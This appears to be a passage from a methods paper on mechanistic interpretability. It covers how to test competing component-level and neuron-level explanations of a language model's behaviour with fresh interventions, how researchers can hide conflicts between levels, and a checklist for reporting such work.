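Suppose that, in a component-level account of pythia-1b, the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb only through the layer-13 head, while a neuron-level account includes a second route through other heads. The researcher could run the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replace the subject's activations with those from a plural version, and hold the layer-13 head's output at its value from the singular run. The component-level account predicts no change in the choice of verb, while the neuron-level account might predict a shift of 20–30% towards the plural.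 A measured shift of 25% would mean the layer-13 head isn't the only route, and no shift would mean the neuron-level account is wrong about the second route. A shift of 80% would count against both accounts.

Neuroscience has a good example of such a test. Hu and colleagues describe a motor area of the mouse brain in which neurons on both sides stay active while the animal prepares to move. Each side might sustain its activity on its own, or the two sides might support each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. They couldn't have told the two explanations apart by recording normal activity.

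The full check, which uses explanations at two levels to predict the effect of the same unseen intervention, is still only a proposal, but researchers have used parts of it. Zhang and colleagues chose their measure of family structure on 50 families of concepts, then applied it unchanged to new ones. The correlations that their theory predicted weakened only slightly, from −0.68 to −0.61 in layer 6 and from −0.93 to −0.91 in layer 11. This is much better evidence than the original correlations alone, although it concerns the structure of a dictionary and not the effect of an intervention.

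New prompts alone may not make an intervention a fresh test of an explanation. For example, the alignment maps failed on unfamiliar names. It is safer to change something the explanation could have relied on by accident, such as the vocabulary, the replacement value or the combination of units.

A researcher can repair a claim that fails an intervention test, for example by adding an exception. Because the repair is based on the result of that test, the repaired claim needs a new one. If each test leads to another exception, the researcher should reject the claim.

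### Ways to hide a conflict

All of these remedies involve choices that a researcher can make to reach a preferred answer, such as reporting only the level that supports it. On IOI, someone could cite the component ablations to argue that the behaviour is easy to remove, or the neuron ablations to argue that it is robust. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing every level they examined, including those that gave an unwelcome result.

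Tuning an alignment until it passes is harder to spot. Even with simple maps, trying many layers, positions and subspace sizes makes a false claim more likely to pass by chance. Choosing among statistics has the same effect. In layer 11, the families clearly beat randomly assembled ones on the measure that Zhang and colleagues selected, but not on the one they had used in layer 6. They also disclose that they replaced the measure they had registered in advance after finding that it depended mostly on family size. Readers can allow for such choices only if researchers report them.

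Averaging can hide a conflict completely. A score of 14% for the language of a city averaged near-perfect results in two groups with very poor results elsewhere, and described neither. Reconciling two contributions that differ for a real reason also hides the conflict. Before averaging, it is worth plotting the results by input and by level to see whether they form separate groups.

### A reporting checklist

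For two explanations of one behaviour, a complete report gives:

- Each claim in full, with its units, metric, inputs, baseline, intervention, formula and uncertainty.
- Every level and method tried, including those left out of the main account.
- The share of inputs that each claim covers, and a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs.
- For learned features, the dictionary's size and type, its reconstruction loss and, as Barez and colleagues recommend, how many features recur when the dictionary is retrained.
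- How far the results vary at one level when the prompts, random start or attribution method change.
- The gap between levels wherever contributions have to sum, with its standard error and the share due to error terms.
- Original contributions beside any reconciled ones.
- The effects of removing units alone and together, if the claim concerns backups or partners.
- IIA for swaps that should change the output, separately from those that shouldn't, with the score of a randomly initialised network for comparison.
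- The type of alignment map, and how many layers, positions and sizes the search covered.
- The unexplained remainder, as a number with its metric.
- A fresh intervention, with the prediction from each level, the date of the predictions and the result.
- Any claim that the researcher rejected or narrowed, and the experiment that led to the change.
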